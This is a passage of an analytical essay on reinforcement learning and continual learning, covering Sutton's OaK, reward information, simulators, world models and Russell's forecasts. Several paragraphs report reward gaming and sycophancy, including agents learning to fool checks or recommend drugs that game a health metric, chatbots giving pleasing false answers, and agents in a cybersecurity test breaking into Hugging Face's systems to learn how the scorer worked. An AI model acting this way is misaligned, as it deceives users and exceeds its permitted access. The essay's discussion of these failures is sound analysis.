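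Of all the proposals, OaK comes closest to what Russell wanted when he asked for machines that discover actions. In earlier methods, skills learnt only from the main reward tended to disappear. OaK gives each skill its own goal, so the agent has a reason to keep it as a unit.

The difficulty then becomes choosing the features. A hundred simple features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and most of these combinations would make pointless subtasks. For example, a baby that tried to hear a bell while touching a blue object with its left foot would learn little of use. The agent therefore has to guess which features are worth pursuing, and then build further features from them. According to The Tech, this is one of the technical problems researchers still have to solve.

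Another is continual learning. Sutton told the MIT audience "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he had no large-scale example of OaK to show. But in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed solution gives every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, as in the experiments by Dohare and colleagues.

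The two-weight network described earlier shows why he wants both. Only the first weight affects the new task, so a tiny learning rate for that weight would protect the old answer but prevent the network from learning the new one. Adding a unit that responds only to the new input could supply the missing amount without changing the old answer.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, rather than apply such algorithms to an existing one, so that it learns how to learn as it acquires its knowledge. That would make OaK expensive to test at the scale of a frontier model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to start a laboratory, which he and Javed call Oak Lab.

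### How much a reward can teach

A common objection to reinforcement learning is that a reward carries very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded gives, on average,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 per cent it is only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the failure that one would have expected.

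Text provides far more information than a reward does. At a perplexity of 20.5, the figure given earlier for GPT-3, each word provides about 4.4 bits, so 10,000 words provide about 44,000. If a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning on a problem it solves 1 per cent of the time, the reward provides less than a 500,000th of the information it would get from reading a text of that length.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, since most of the information in a text concerns the choice of words and doesn't help to solve problems. An agent can also learn a lot from a signal that carries little information. AlphaZero got at most 1 bit from the result of each game of Go and still became stronger than any person, though it also learnt from the better moves that its search found. Few agents outside games have such a reliable way to learn more from each result.

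Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has tried to estimate from benchmark charts for OpenAI's reasoning models how much computation reinforcement learning needs to improve a model. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, quotes his conclusion that total computation for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a million-fold to give a boost similar to that from one GPT generation to the next. That equals six successive tenfold increases, each about the size of the one reported between o1 and o3.

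Ord's estimate depends on a few public data points, and he presents it as the best that outsiders could do without a well-fitted trend. Khatri and colleagues had already published such a trend, but it predicts only a model's performance on questions similar to those it trained on. The large gains of 2026 don't refute Ord, because developers also changed the models' size, their training on text and the software around them.

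The main reply is that an agent can learn from much more than success or failure. Silver and colleagues point out that it can also learn to predict future reward and observations, and can watch what other agents do. Error messages help too, as when the billing agent's export crashed and the reward would have indicated only that the attempt had failed. If the agent had considered 1,000 causes equally likely, an error message identifying the right one would have provided about 10 bits of information, as much as about 120 results at 0.08 bits each.

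Self-distillation is one way to get this information into the weights. In the version described earlier, a copy of the model is given a worked example and provides a target for every token. An error message could replace the example, so that the model reassesses its failed attempt using the message and then learns to make the better choices without it. The agent would get thousands of targets from one attempt instead of a single number. But the targets are only as good as the model's understanding of the message, and much of that understanding comes from text. This reply therefore makes reinforcement learning look more practical, but also more dependent on earlier training on text.

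### Who supplies the tasks and the rewards

Richer feedback is little use if nobody can say what counts as success. Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of measurable results, such as sales, exam marks, error rates and energy use. Their agents would use a second network to turn these measurements into a reward based on what the user wants. For a user who asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. It would change the combination if the user became dissatisfied.

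Any such measure can be gamed. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower the resting heart rate without improving fitness, so an agent rewarded for a low heart rate could learn to recommend them. Silver and Sutton expect people's complaints to correct such mistakes often, though they concede this isn't guaranteed. People have to notice a mistake before they can complain about it, and a user who is pleased to see their heart rate fall may not notice.

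Tricks are especially dangerous on hard tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task properly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the check once in 1,000. It then earns ten out of every eleven rewards by fooling the check, so training makes the trick common long before the agent has learnt the task. An imperfect check may therefore do little harm on easy tasks but be useless on the harder ones that would extend the agent's abilities.

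This already happens when the reward depends on people's approval. In ERR Novaator's interview *TI pioneer*, Russell says that reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please their users, so they give the answers people expect even when these are false. Paul Christiano, who helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in October 2026 that the method is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He was talking about safety, but the problem also limits what a model can learn, because people can't reliably reward work they can't judge.

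Automatic scoring has its own problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Although this happened during a test, not a training run, it shows how far capable agents may go to find out what a scorer rewards.

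Somebody also has to build the environments in which agents practise. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build them for skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. Sutton and Javed doubt that this can go on for long. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that there will always be more to learn than people can prepare agents for. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out the physics before they could generate suitable practice data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

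Sonya Huang, an interviewer on Sequoia Capital's podcast, objected that several newer companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that the companies' engineers have to keep correcting the simulators against the real world, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. This is a reasonable goal for a drone that can crash a few times without serious harm. A car can't learn about pedestrians that way, so people will probably keep building simulators wherever mistakes are dangerous.

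### Why drill a model that can learn?

Patel treats the spending on these environments as evidence that AGI is not close. He argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training models to use Excel beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might one day use.

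Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at a dinner with the biologist called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job is full of small tasks like this one.

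A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose it costs $20,000 to train a model for a task that takes one person an hour a week, at $50 an hour. The training would pay for itself in 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. If a thousand laboratories could use the same model for that task, it would pay for itself in less than three days. Drilling therefore makes sense for skills that many users share, as Patel accepts for browsers and terminals, but it is a poor way to learn the habits of one laboratory.

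People who expect AGI soon also reply that drilling may be how developers build the human-like learner. They argue that models that are good enough at programming and experiments could automate AI research, and then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a company with this plan would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

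In a comment published with the essay, a reader replies that the models would only have to speed up ordinary research. If human-like learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, then in a few years 5 to 15 years of work would remain. Models that could do all the coding and some of the analysis by then might compress that work into 1 to 3 years. The reader also suggests that practice in enough different environments might give models agency, much as text gave them common sense, and produce an agent that can work out an unfamiliar situation as it goes along.

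It then makes the less familiar point that the learner need not be a single agent. Tens of thousands of copies could collect experience, decide which skills they lacked, and build environments to practise them. Even if each skill took 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, the group might learn a new job faster than a person would. This would not work for something like winning a war, because nobody can send each copy to fight a different war.

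Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Frontier models went from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to working out most of its unfamiliar games, as one would expect if varied training produces agents that can adapt. But that adaptation lasts only as long as a game. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents still often failed to carry what they had learnt from one task to the next, and this is the ability Patel cares about most. His argument fails as a strict dilemma, because drilling could be a step towards a better learner. The spending on drilling is still some evidence that developers don't expect to have such a learner very soon.

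Patel's forecast seems to have changed little since June 2025, when he gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032. In December he expected early versions of continual learning in 2026, human-level versions 5 to 10 years later, and AGI within a decade or two.

### Whether world models matter more

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, emphasizes world models, which predict how a situation will change. The Tech describes him as a critic of scaling language models and reports that he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that uses other methods.

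*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail for a similar view. It treats text as an incomplete record of what is happening in the world. The sentence "she put the key back" could describe a key on a hook, in a drawer or under a flowerpot, so a model can predict such sentences well without tracking where the key is. The paper argues that this does little harm in a short answer, but that errors build up over a long plan.

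To test the idea, the researchers invented a game called FLUX, with rules written in ordinary language. They converted the rules into a simulator that records the exact state of play, and used reinforcement learning to train agents in it. These agents won about 79 per cent of their games, compared with 11 per cent for language models that played from the text. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state.

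The result is less damaging to language models than it looks, because the winning agents had a correct simulator and could practise in it, while the language models had neither. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from tracking the state. A fairer comparison would let the language models use the simulator as a tool. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this when it wrote its own program to predict the guards in the ARC-AGI-3 maze.

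The experiment is also an odd argument against reinforcement learning, because the winners learnt by reinforcement learning. MuZero and DreamerV3 had already combined it with world models they learnt themselves. Silver and Sutton want their agents to have world models too, so that a health assistant could predict how a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep before recommending either. The objection applies to the simple form of reinforcement learning that developers have documented for language models, but much less to advanced forms like these.

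World models may even need something like trial and error. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only by watching can mistake correlation for cause. A system that watched a street might learn that umbrellas appear shortly before rain and conclude that they cause it. If it could open an umbrella on a clear day, it would find out that they don't. An agent that acts collects this sort of evidence routinely.

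Sutton agrees that learned models are missing. He says on the podcast that nobody has yet learnt a model and then planned with it, although he allows that there may be a counterexample. MuZero is an obvious one. Javed narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself. That version is much easier to defend, since MuZero plans one move at a time. A world model also helps with the information problem, because the agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from its rewards. The remaining dispute is about how much of an agent's learning should come from prediction and how much from reward.

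### Russell's forecast of a return to explicit knowledge

In 2022, Russell predicted that over the coming decade AI would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns everything between input and output. Systems would again consist of separate parts with clear meanings, built on logic and probability, and deep learning would connect them to raw perception. He knew that many colleagues disagreed. He stressed that nobody would have to write these parts by hand, since a system could learn them from data, much as people have learnt science.

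By late 2026 the central part of the forecast looks wrong. The frontier models are still large networks that developers train on text and then with reinforcement learning. But the systems built around them make more use of explicit representations. Astra wrote its proofs of Erdős's conjectures in Lean, and agents write programs, run tests and keep notes. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement Russell described, because the network does most of the reasoning and uses logic when it needs an exact answer.

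His reasons have held up better than his conclusion. One was that a system needs prior knowledge to generalise from a few examples. That seems right, but training on text turned out to give networks that knowledge. Another was that it is very useful to be able to improve a system by telling it something instead of retraining it. Language models can now be improved this way too, at least until the context window is cleared. He also valued explicit representations because people can inspect them and reason about them rigorously. Networks still lack this advantage, and researchers need elaborate experiments to find out even part of what a model is thinking.

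His forecast runs until about 2032, so it could still come true. In the interview with ERR Novaator, Russell says that the 2020 edition of his textbook already explained how to build and train the kind of network behind today's language models. In a new edition, he would first add that the models have grown. This suggests a field that has continued in the same direction more than one that has turned back.

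### Sharing the work between methods

Sutton rejects his reputation for wanting agents to learn everything from scratch. On Sequoia Capital's podcast he says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed accepts any amount of pre-training as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. According to the podcast's summary, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The Tech reports that he has also called them a "dead end" for superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if he means that the models have something valuable but that more of the same training won't supply the rest.

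He has become more cautious about the rest. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that current technology needed only appropriately chosen algorithms. A year later he told audiences that one of those algorithms, for reliable continual learning, did not exist yet. Reward alone does not make continual learning reliable, because a network can overwrite what it has learned whether it is trained on rewards or on correct answers.

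A middle position is that reinforcement learning supplies some of the missing capabilities and other methods supply the rest. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggests one form this could take. Many specialised agents would do different jobs, each learning from its own experience. A central model would then use distillation to absorb what they had learnt, in batches, and pass it on to all of them. The agents could use reward to learn what worked, and distillation would preserve those lessons.

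Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand agents that work as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would seldom see anything important that the others had missed. Javed worries about competition between users. He says that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, already updates some of its models with batches of data from many users, and he counts this as continual learning. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want to teach it something else.

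Both worries apply to the billing agent. If it learnt to reconcile a large bank's statements, thousands of firms could use the skill, so it would belong in a shared model. The tone that one client prefers in a letter is of no use to anyone else, and it would have almost no effect on training in a batch of data from 100,000 users. The firm would need its own copy of the model, and a way for that copy to learn the client's preference from a dozen reactions without forgetting how to do the accounts.
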